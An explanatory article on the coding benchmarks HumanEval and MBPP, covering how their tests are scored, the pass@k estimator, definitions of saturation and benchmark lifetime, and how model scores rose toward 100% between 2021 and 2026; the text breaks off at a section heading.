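# Why HumanEval, MBPP and similar short coding benchmarks saturate, and how benchmark lifetimes are measured

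## What a coding benchmark measures and when it stops being informative

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are sets of short Python exercises that researchers use to test how well language models write code. A language model learns from large amounts of text, much of it source code, to continue whatever text it receives, so it can follow a description of a program with the program itself. OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021 with 164 problems, and Google published MBPP the same year with 974. Both became standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that developers use to compare models.

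Within about four years of their release, the strongest models solved nearly all of HumanEval and over 90% of MBPP, so the scores no longer showed which strong model was better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of machine-written code, describes both benchmarks as saturated, the usual term for this condition. Researchers define saturation in more than one way, and understanding the definitions requires knowing what a score on such a test consists of.

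### How a test runs

For every problem, the model receives a short text and has to write a function, a named piece of code that takes input and returns a result. In HumanEval, the text contains the function's name, its arguments and a docstring, which is a note in Python code describing what the function does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced HumanEval, includes a problem whose docstring describes a function that returns "true" if a given number is prime and "false" otherwise. Seven examples follow, including 6 (false), 101 (true) and 1 (false).

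The model then writes the body of the function. Software cuts the output off where the model starts something new, such as another function, and runs what remains in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the computer from broken or malicious programs. A fixed list of unit tests calls the function on inputs chosen in advance and compares each result with the correct one. The problem counts as solved only if every result matches. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes MBPP as having three.

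In the 2021 paper, OpenAI tested a code-writing model called Codex. One of its wrong answers to the prime-number problem is a function that tries dividing the number by every integer from 2 up to the number minus one and returns "true" if none divides it evenly. This works for 6 and 101, but for 1 there are no integers to try, so the function returns "true" even though 1 is not prime. Three of the eight Codex answers that the paper prints for this problem passed.

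Running the model's code replaced an older method, which scored a program by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a common measure of overlap, for correct and incorrect Codex programs and found that the two groups had largely the same range of scores. Two programs can do the same job with very different text, and changing a single character can make a correct program wrong.

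A pass means only that the function gave the right results on the chosen inputs. The function may still fail on other inputs, and the tests don't measure readability, speed or security. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark of server-side programs, in which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

A model can write different programs for the same problem, depending on how its tokens are chosen. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same program. Under sampling, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance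 Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 models with sampling turned off to make the results repeatable.

Pass@1 is the share of problems that one generated program solves. Pass@k is the share that at least one of k generated programs solves. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate exactly k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of programs per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and computed

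pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. C(n, k) counts all the groups of k programs that one could pick from the n, and C(n−c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for one problem, 2 of them pass, and k is 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five programs, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so the estimate for this problem is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. When k = 1, the estimate is c/n, the fraction of programs that pass, which is 0.2 here. When fewer than k programs fail, the estimate is exactly 1 because every group of k includes a success.

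A tempting shortcut takes the observed pass rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672. On average that method comes out too low, for a reason that takes a few steps to see:

- If each program passes independently with true probability p, any given group of k programs fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k.
- The fraction in the formula is the share of groups that fail entirely. Over many repetitions it therefore averages (1 − p)^k, and the estimate averages the true pass@k, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimator.
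- The shortcut puts c/n in place of p. For k above 1, the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so a repetition with an unluckily low c/n raises the failure term by more than an equally lucky one reduces it.

Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remained even with more than five times k programs per problem. A model can therefore look better under the shortcut just because its developers generated more programs.

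Pass@k for a large k is unrealistic for most users, because someone has to know which of the k programs is correct. It also approaches 100% much sooner than pass@1. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would have a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which helps when only one of the 100 has to work.

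Scores also depend on the type of model tested. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and good replies so that it does what a user asks. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small model for robots and cars, describes turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one with several million sample conversations. The model has no reasoning mode because the extra text would slow its replies.

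### Saturation, stagnation and lifetime

A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to show that one model is better than another, with a gap between their scores larger than chance alone would often produce. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of saturation on the loss of this ability among the best models. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. The ceiling can be below 100%. If the tests for 5 problems out of 100 reject every correct program, even a model that solves every problem correctly will score only 95%.

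A benchmark has stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, for example when five models all score about 40% and the gaps between them are no larger than the noise. The task is still unsolved, so a new kind of model may later pull ahead and make the benchmark useful again. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of both definitions because two models can both beat people and still differ measurably from each other.

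Stagnation and saturation are harder to tell apart in data than by definition. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has reached. The best model is therefore always at the ceiling, and a stagnated benchmark can look saturated. They acknowledge that poor estimates of noise and ceilings blur the distinction. The saturation index they compute from leaderboards mainly measures how tightly the top scores cluster.

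Both conditions depend on the group of models tested, so the same benchmark can be exhausted for the strongest models and still rank small ones well. Yang and colleagues tested five base models of about one billion parameters or fewer, which scored from 13.4% to 28.1% on HumanEval and from 23.6% to 37.0% on MBPP. Among the twelve base models of seven to nine billion parameters in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, eleven scored between 16.3% and 71.7% on HumanEval. The twelfth, Granite 3.3 8B, scored 0.0% on HumanEval but 48.5% on MBPP, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a lack of skill. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports HumanEval and MBPP scores for base models of about eight billion parameters, but adds a harder set of problems because the two benchmarks no longer separate strong models.

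A problem that every model in a group solves, or that every model fails, doesn't help rank them because it affects all their scores equally. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that the informative problems in a benchmark are those close in difficulty to the current frontier, and that these change as models improve. Yang and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks were too hard for small models of about 0.6 billion parameters, which made the measurements unstable.

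Some researchers therefore define saturation problem by problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a problem as saturated in its main analysis when the three strongest reference models of a half-year all solve it on the first attempt, though weaker models may still fail it. The paper also tries stricter definitions that require up to eight of the strongest models to succeed, and its revised estimates of ability change most for the weaker models.

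A benchmark's lifetime is the time from its release until, by some stated criterion, it stops separating the strongest models. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, gives a lifetime of about two years for GPQA, a set of hard science questions from the end of 2023 that in his view only really saturated in the winter of 2025. This is his judgement of when the scores had flattened out, and a fixed threshold could give another date. A benchmark may still separate the strongest models after developers stop reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a company may drop a test because of its cost, or because the result does not suit the way it wants to present a model.

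### Two readings of a near-perfect score

A model that solves nearly every problem may have mastered the skill, which is the outcome a benchmark's makers should want. Burnham argued on the Epoch AI podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", and that even a test on which models score 100% at release is useful, because people then know what those models can do. He expects a model that does well on a benchmark to do well on similar tasks, unless it was trained on the test itself.

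People disagree about which tasks count as "similar." His colleague Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA to have much larger economic effects than such models actually had. We can safely infer from a high HumanEval score only that a model can usually write a small, self-contained function from a clear description, not that it can write large programs from vague requirements.

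In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same ability. A high score may therefore reflect a model's general strength as much as the skill the test is supposed to isolate.

A high score, or a tie among high scores, may instead result from a defect in the measurement. There may be so few unit tests that faulty programs pass. Problems and their solutions may have leaked into the training data, so that a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. Or the problems may be too few or too easy to distinguish real differences between models from noise. Akhtar and colleagues warn that in this last case models can have similar leaderboard scores but differ in robustness or in how well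 they handle unfamiliar tasks.

A near-perfect score can reflect both skill and defects in the benchmark, and testing the model on new problems of the same difficulty can tell them apart. If the model does as well on the new problems, its skill is real, but if its score drops, leaked answers are a likely cause. If two models tie on the benchmark but score differently on a longer or harder one, the original was too coarse to separate them.

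Kadam made a roughly similar comparison using techniques meant to improve generated code, such as having the model revise its program after automatic checks. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem, almost every technique lowered the pass@1 of the two models with the highest initial scores, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming-contest problems from after the models' training data ended, no technique changed the share of correct programs by more than the margin of error. Kadam attributes much of the loss to HumanEval+ itself, which is probably contaminated and leaves the strongest models little room to improve. Memorization would be consistent with this pattern, since revising a correct program recalled from memory can break it. But contest problems are also much harder than HumanEval's, so the comparison does not establish that memorization is the cause.

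## 2021: What HumanEval and MBPP contained and how models first scored

OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021 together with Codex. Google, working independently, published MBPP a month later with evaluations of its own language models.

### How OpenAI and Google built the sets

Engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand to avoid testing recall, because Codex's training data already included solutions to many public exercises. That data came from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and amounted to 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering. Chen and colleagues mention more than ten repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They also caution that writing the problems by hand does not guarantee that every one is new.

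Each problem comes with tests and a reference solution. *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024) shows one of the simplest, in which the model has to write a function called "strlen" that returns the length of a string. The docstring gives two examples, the empty string and "abc". The three tests use the empty string, "x" and the nine-letter string "asdasnakj". The reference solution is a single line that calls Python's built-in length function.

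Crowdworkers at Google with basic knowledge of Python wrote the problems in MBPP, according to *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). For each problem, they were asked to write a short statement, one self-contained function that solved it, and three tests. The statement had to be clear enough for a person to turn it into code without asking questions, and workers could consult the internet. The 974 reference solutions have a median length of 5 lines and a maximum of 50. Austin and colleagues labelled 100 random problems, allowing several labels per problem, and found that 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists and 19 involved text.

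A typical MBPP problem reads "Write a function to find m number of multiples of n." Its three tests check that the function returns [3, 6, 9, 12] when m is 4 and n is 3, [5, 10] when m is 2 and n is 5, and the first nine even numbers when m is 9 and n is 2. The reference solution builds the list with Python's built-in `range`.

An MBPP problem statement does not name the function, so the model has to find the name in the tests. Google put all three tests into the prompt and used the same three to decide whether the program passed, which meant a program could pass by handling only the tested inputs. One problem is to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on). The tests use 383, which is a Woodall number, and two numbers that aren't. Google's largest model wrote a program that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else, and it passed. Such cases seem to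 have been rare, since the model solved only three fewer problems when the prompt contained one test instead of three.

Austin and colleagues also found problems that were ambiguous or oddly built. One problem was to find the number of squares in a rectangle, with no further detail, and some functions took a list and its length as separate inputs. They checked and corrected a subset by hand. Their paper gives the size of this subset as 426 problems, but the *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, describes a file of 427.

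MBPP scores can be based on different sets of problems. Google reported results on 500 of the benchmark's 974 problems and kept 374 for further training, 90 for validation and 10 as prompt examples. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 378 problems for both MBPP and MBPP+, the version with more tests.

### The first scores

OpenAI made Codex by further training, or fine-tuning, a general language model from its GPT-3 family on the GitHub code. The largest version of Codex had 12 billion parameters and reached a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 70.2% of the problems according to the paper's abstract and 72.3% according to its table of results. The GPT-3 model of the same size, without the training on code, solved none of the problems with one try. The best-known GPT-3 model is a different one,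 with 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI also trained a version called Codex-S on problems that resembled HumanEval's. About 10,000 came from contest and interview-preparation websites, and about 40,000 came from functions in open-source projects. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one program per problem and 77.5% with 100. Chen and colleagues measured the one-program score (pass@1) at a temperature of 0. At 0.8, the same model scored 32.2%.

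| Model | Benchmark | One program per problem | At least one success among many |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, 12 billion parameters | HumanEval | 0% | near 0% (100 programs) |
| Tabnine, a code-completion product | HumanEval | 2.6% | 7.6% (100 programs) |
| GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters | HumanEval | 11.6% | 27.7% (100 programs) |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | HumanEval | 28.8% | 70.2% (100 programs) |
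| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | HumanEval | 37.7% | 77.5% (100 programs) |
| Google's largest model, 137 billion parameters | MBPP | about 17% | 59.6% (80 programs) |

Google's headline result of 59.6% counted a problem as solved if any of 80 programs passed, so it is not comparable with a pass@1 score. Only about 17% of the individual programs passed, and for many of the solved problems, just one or two of the 80 worked. Google also had not trained its model on source code beyond what appeared on ordinary web pages.

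The prompt also affected the score. Google showed the model three other solved problems before each test problem. Without these examples, the model solved 43.2% of the problems. The total rose to 66.4% when a problem counted as solved if any of several sets of examples led to a correct program.

*MultiPL-E* (2022), which extends both benchmarks to other programming languages, reports a pass@1 of 60.3% for a Codex model on the Python version of MBPP. Google's 59.6% isn't directly comparable, because its model had 80 tries per problem and Codex had one. Google's single-try rate of about 17% is a better comparison, but still a rough one because *MultiPL-E* added function headers to the prompts.

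*MultiPL-E* also found MBPP easier than HumanEval in all but 6 of 57 combinations of model and programming language. It recommends HumanEval as the more useful of the two because HumanEval ranks models at least as well with far fewer problems. HumanEval was also quick to run. The instructions for *human-eval*, the checking software OpenAI released, show a run of 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem, that took about 16 minutes.

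### Early signs of a short life

Given 100 tries per problem, Codex-S wrote at least one passing program for about 127 of the 164 HumanEval problems, though often not on the first try. Raising pass@1 therefore mostly meant making correct programs more likely, which is easier than teaching a model to solve problems it can't solve at all. Chen and colleagues raised Codex-S from 37.7% to 44.5% without changing the model. They generated 100 programs per problem and, without running any, kept the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability according to the model.

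The difficulty of the problems varied widely. Chen and colleagues give the chance that one program from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes for three examples:

- **0.9** for adding 1 to every number in a list.
- **0.17** for adding up the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list.
- **0.005** for decoding a string. The prompt contains a function that cuts a string into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each full group to its end, and the model has to write the function that undoes this.

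A model with a 0.17 chance of solving a problem on each try solves it at least once in ten independent tries about 84% of the time. At 0.005, even 100 tries produce a success only about 39% of the time. Later models could differ on the list problem only within the last tenth of its range, so most of the measured difference between them would have to come from problems like the third. A later section covers the statistics.

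HumanEval and MBPP contained few hard problems. For *PythonSaga*, five computer science postgraduates rated all of HumanEval and a random sample of 164 MBPP problems as easy, medium or hard. By majority vote, they rated 84.8% of HumanEval easy and only one problem (0.6%) hard. In the MBPP sample, they rated 89.6% easy and none hard. These ratings are subjective, and all five students agreed on only about 40% of the problems. The students rated the problems after 2021, but the problems had not changed since then.

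Harder benchmarks already existed in 2021. Chen and colleagues also ran Codex on APPS, a set of problems from programming contests and similar websites. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 4.1% at the introductory level, 0.14% at the interview level and 0.02% at the competition level.

Scores also rose smoothly with model size. Codex models with 12 million, 300 million and 12 billion parameters had a pass@1 of 2.0%, 13.2% and 28.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the score as a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Austin and colleagues found that MBPP scores rose in a straight line on the same logarithmic scale, over models from 244 million to 137 billion parameters.

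These curves made further progress predictable, but they did not suggest that increasing model size alone would soon saturate the benchmark. Codex gained about 7.5 percentage points between 2.5 and 12 billion parameters. At that pace, it would have needed more than six further tenfold increases in size to reach 100%, although an S-shaped curve gets steeper before it flattens, so fewer might have been enough.

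Changing the training data was a cheaper way to raise scores. GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and only a small share of code in its training data, did about as well as a Codex model 20 times smaller. Codex-S beat Codex models of the same size by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1. For Google's models, brief fine-tuning on 374 MBPP problems added about 10 points at most sizes. Developers could therefore raise scores considerably by training on short, well-specified functions, even if no test problems leaked into the training data.

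Some of the models' failures on MBPP came from flaws in the problems. Austin and colleagues tested their models on 100 problems that appear in both the original and the hand-checked set. With 80 tries per problem, the largest model solved 63% of the original versions and 79% of the corrected ones. The gain came from corrected tests as well as clearer wording. The editors had changed the text of 56 problems and the tests of 30, and 71 had at least one kind of change. Some edits added a missing detail, for example that a nested list has to be flattened before its numbers are added up. Others fixed tests that required results in a particular order when the order did not matter.

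The largest model solved 16 of the 100 problems only in the corrected version, and none only in the original. About two of the 16 had not changed, so chance explains a little of the gain. The benchmark's own faults probably caused the original failures on most of the other 14. If developers keep flawed problems, the highest achievable score may be below 100%, but correcting them raises scores and leaves less room to separate better models.

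Some of the tests were also too lenient. One MBPP problem asked for a program that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string, but no test used a string with more than two occurrences. All the passing programs deleted every occurrence. To see how common this was, Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 problems. Google's model solved 33 of them under the original tests and 29 under both sets, so roughly 12% of its apparent successes failed the tougher tests. Researchers found more such gaps in both benchmarks from 2023 on.

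Publishing the benchmarks created another weakness, because later models could train on them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval* warns that later collections of GitHub code will probably include the benchmark, since OpenAI released it there. In 2021, Google found little overlap between MBPP's solutions and its own training data, but it could check only for models that already existed.

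### What both sets leave out

Austin and colleagues called their benchmark programs "short and simple" and wrote that the set did not yet capture the breadth of programming. Chen and colleagues compared HumanEval's problems to easy job-interview questions in difficulty. They expected a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course to solve a larger share of its problems than the 12-billion-parameter Codex.

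HumanEval's clearest gap is that it doesn't test whether a model can work with existing code. Every function in it is standalone, using only what comes with Python. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of Java and Python, more than 70% of functions relied on code that doesn't come with the language, such as an installed library or another part of the same project. *DevEval* (2024) reports a similar share, 73.8%, across 500 real projects, and those functions used an average of 3.2 outside elements each. To write one, a programmer has to find the right pieces and use them correctly, which a model can't do from a docstring alone.

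Yu and colleagues then built a benchmark from 230 Python and 230 Java functions in real projects. The Python solutions have 32 lines on average, compared with 7.8 in HumanEval. All three models they tested, including ChatGPT, did substantially worse on functions with outside dependencies than on standalone ones.

The problems also cover a narrow range of programming concepts. Annotators for the *PythonSaga* study assigned each problem the one concept they considered most important, from a list of 38. Five basic concepts, such as mathematics and simple data structures, covered 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample. No problem fell under 14 of the concepts, including trees, graphs and object-oriented programming.

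The benchmarks also lack long specifications. MBPP's descriptions are usually one sentence. Chen and colleagues tested longer ones separately by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They remarked that a person who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number of them. Since HumanEval has few long chains, its average score barely reflects this weakness.

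Neither benchmark covers debugging, which takes up much of a programmer's time. The model cannot read an error message and try again. Austin and colleagues studied this separately by having people give Google's model up to four one-sentence hints on each of 50 problems. The share solved rose from 30% to over 65%. Some hints pointed out a forgotten import, and others explained a requirement that was visible only in the tests.

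The same paper also tested whether Google's largest model could predict a program's output for a given input. In several versions of the task, the model was right less than 29% of the time, even though the programs were MBPP's own short solutions.

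## 2022 to 2026: How scores rose towards 100% and who still reports them

In 2021, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one program per problem. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 97.6%. MBPP scores rose similarly, but the best levelled off at about 94%.

Some published scores measure a single program that comes straight from the model. Others measure an assisted system, in which software around the model runs the program and returns error messages to the model for another attempt, or picks one of several candidates. An assisted score depends on this software and the extra attempts as well as on the model, so it isn't comparable with the model's own pass@1.

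### The climb from 30% to 99%

Progress was slow at first. CodeGen, a family of open models that Salesforce released in 2022, barely improved on Codex. Liu, Xia and colleagues ran 26 models in the same set-up for *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). The largest CodeGen model, with 16 billion parameters, solved 32.9% of HumanEval under greedy decoding.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did far better, but its published HumanEval scores vary. OpenAI reported 67%, while Liu and colleagues measured 88.4%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), which collects scores from many papers, lists 82% and notes that results are inconsistent across papers.

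Differences in set-up probably explain most of this gap. There was a similar gap for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI reported 48.1% for it, and Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Evaluators have to choose the prompt, the temperature and the rule for extracting the function from the model's reply. In tests from spring 2023, GPT-4 scored about 73% with one prompt and about 85% with another. GPT-3.5 scored below 50% through OpenAI's chat interface and 74% through an interface that continues a text. HumanEval's prompts are unfinished code, so continuing them is the more natural task. OpenAI also updated its models after release, so part of the gap may be a real improvement.

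Scores also depend on the decoding method. In tests by Liu and colleagues, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, a tuned version of Meta's Code Llama, solved 73.2% of HumanEval with greedy decoding but 61.6% with sampling at its best temperature.

In 2024, several models passed 90% on HumanEval. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list GPT-4o at 90.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 92.1% in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*. They used published scores where these existed and ran the other tests themselves, so the figures don't all come from the same set-up. Their results table gives 97.6% for o1-mini, which is 160 of the 164 problems, but their abstract gives 96.2%. No whole number of problems gives 96.2%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.

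*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists 99.4%, or 163 of the 164 problems, as the best HumanEval score as of April 2025. LLMDebugger, an assisted system, achieved this score with OpenAI's o1. When a program fails a test visible to the system, LLMDebugger splits the program into small blocks and records the variables' values after each one. The model then checks each block against the task description and writes a corrected program.

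Xu and colleagues date this score to June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first o1 model. They explain in a footnote that the dates refer to the publication of a paper, an agent or a model, so the date doesn't show when anyone measured the score. HyperAI, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the score under the original LLMDebugger paper, which predates o1. The site also lists 98.2% for LLMDebugger with GPT-4o, which is 13 more problems than GPT-4o solved alone in the comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues.

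The best MBPP score in the *Web-Bench* list, 94.2% from March 2025, also comes from an assisted system, QualityFlow with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 91.0%.

The highest HumanEval score for a model without assistance is 99.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI reports it in the results table of *simple evals*, its public collection of testing code. Solving 163 of the 164 problems would round to 99.4%, so OpenAI probably averaged over several programs per problem.

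*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) collects the scores of assisted systems. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) compares prompting methods on GPT-5 and older models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem.

| Published | Model or system | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | Type | Source |
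|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8 | – | Single program | Chen and colleagues |
| July 2021 | Codex-S | 37.7 | – | Single program | Chen and colleagues |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI's figure | 67 | – | Single program | *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* |
| 2023 | GPT-4, outside test | 88.4 | – | Single program | Liu and colleagues |
| 2023 | Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91 | – | Assisted | *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* |
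| 2023 | LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4 | – | Assisted | *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 86.8 | Single program | Yu, Zhao and colleagues |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 | 91.0 | Single program | Yu, Zhao and colleagues |
| 2024 | CodeTree with GPT-4o | 94.5 | – | Assisted | *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* |
| 2024 | o1-mini | 97.6 | 93.9 | Single program | Yu, Zhao and colleagues |
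| March 2025 | QualityFlow with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 94.2 | Assisted | Xu and colleagues |
| By April 2025 | LLMDebugger with o1 | 99.4 | – | Assisted | Xu and colleagues |
| By July 2025 | o4-mini, high setting | 99.3 | – | Single program | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5, five prompting methods | 94.5 to 96.3 | – | Single program | *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* |
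| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, first attempt | 86.6 | 63.8 | Single program | Arimbur |
| April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to five attempts | 96.3 | 93.8 | Assisted | Arimbur |

For single programs on HumanEval, the four marks fell in this order:

- **50%:** GPT-4 has the first score above this mark in the table, in March 2023. An earlier model may have got there first, since a test in May 2023 gave about 62% to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.
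- **80%:** GPT-4 passed it in 2023, but only in outside tests.
- **90%:** GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it in 2024.
- **95%:** o1-mini passed it later in 2024.

Assisted systems reached 90% on HumanEval about a year before unassisted models, with Reflexion scoring 91% in 2023. On MBPP, a Codex model scored 60.3% in the 2022 *MultiPL-E* tests. The table's first MBPP scores above 80% and 90% date from 2024, and none is above 95%.

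### What raised the scores

Training on more code had the clearest early effect. In 2021 it raised the score from 0% for a GPT-3 model to 28.8% for Codex, and two years later it had a similar effect on Llama 2, a general model from Meta. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* gives the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 20.1%. Meta trained Llama 2 further on code to make Code Llama, and Liu and colleagues measured 42.7% for the version of the same size. The two scores come from different set-ups, but the 22.6-point gap between them is much larger than the three-point gap between the same sources' scores for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama.

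Increasing model size raised scores less. Code Llama scored 37.8% with 7 billion parameters and 51.8% with 34 billion, a gain of 14 points.

Developers later raised the scores of small models by improving the training recipe. *daVinci-LLM* compares two 7-billion-parameter models from the same open family. OLMo 2 scored 16.8% on HumanEval and OLMo 3 scored 59.1%. Many things changed between the two, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from code data. In a cleaner experiment from the same paper, a language model replaced fixed rules for filtering low-quality files out of the training code. MBPP rose by 3.4 points and HumanEval by 0.27, equivalent to less than half a problem.

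Instruction tuning produced a larger jump on HumanEval. Yu, Zhao and colleagues list seven coding models both before and after tuning:

| Model | HumanEval, base (%) | HumanEval, tuned (%) | MBPP, base (%) | MBPP, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.9 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 49.4 | 78.6 | 70.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6 | 88.4 | 76.9 | 83.5 |
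| OpenCoder 8B | 66.5 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 53.7 | 85.4 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 65.9 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 56.1 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 80.4 |

On average, tuning added about 26 points on HumanEval but only about 4 on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short, basic functions, so the two gains should have been closer if tuning had simply made the models better programmers.

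Part of the HumanEval gain from tuning may come from models learning how to respond to the request. Evaluators often show base models a few solved problems before each MBPP problem but none before a HumanEval problem. *daVinci-LLM*, for example, uses three for MBPP and none for HumanEval. The solved problems show a base model what a complete answer looks like, so tuning doesn't have to teach it. This is an inference, since Yu, Zhao and colleagues took many of their scores from other reports and the prompts may have differed in other ways. They found that tuning helped less on harder problems. It added 8.5 points to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on their extended version of HumanEval, compared with 26.8 on the original.

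The measured size of the jump also depends on the decoding method. Liu and colleagues tested the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and two tuned versions of it. WizardCoder-CodeLlama gained 21.4 points over the base model with greedy decoding but only 9.6 with sampling, while Phind-CodeLlama gained almost 20 points with either method. Some of the tuning data may also have contained problems similar to the benchmark's, which a later section covers.

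Reasoning models raised scores further from 2024. In the comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, the reasoning model o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 7.4 points on HumanEval and 7.1 on MBPP. The HumanEval gain was most of the roughly ten points GPT-4o had left to gain.

However, reasoning models don't always score higher. In OpenAI's table, o3-mini scored 97.6% and the larger o3 only 88.4%, both at the high setting. On GPQA's science questions, o3 led 83.4% to 77.2%, so it is unlikely to be the weaker model in general.

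Arimbur found a similar reversal between two Google models. On the first attempt at HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73.2% of the problems and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6%. Arimbur attributes the gap to Pro's long reasoning text, which the software that extracts the program from each reply sometimes failed to separate from the code. The same kind of fault might explain o3's score, but OpenAI gives no reason in its table.

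Prompting a model to reason can have much the same effect as training it to. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* compared five prompting methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and GPT-5, a frontier model from 2025. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 68.3% and 95.7% depending on the method, while GPT-5 scored between 94.5% and 96.3%, a range of only three problems. With the best method, the older model therefore matched the newer one.

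Repeated attempts raised scores further. Arimbur ran each program against the benchmark's tests and, if it failed, sent the model the error message and asked for a corrected version, up to four times. Across the seven models, this added 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs and returns a wrong result.

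Arimbur calls these repair scores "cumulative pass@1," but they differ from the usual pass@1 because the model has up to five tries and sees error messages from the same tests that decide the score. Those messages can include the output a test expects.

This matters most on MBPP, where some requirements appear only in the tests. The first prompt contained only the function's header and description. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% of the study's 257 MBPP problems on its first attempt and 86.8% after one error message. Much of that gain may come from learning what the tests required rather than from debugging skill.

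### Who still reports them

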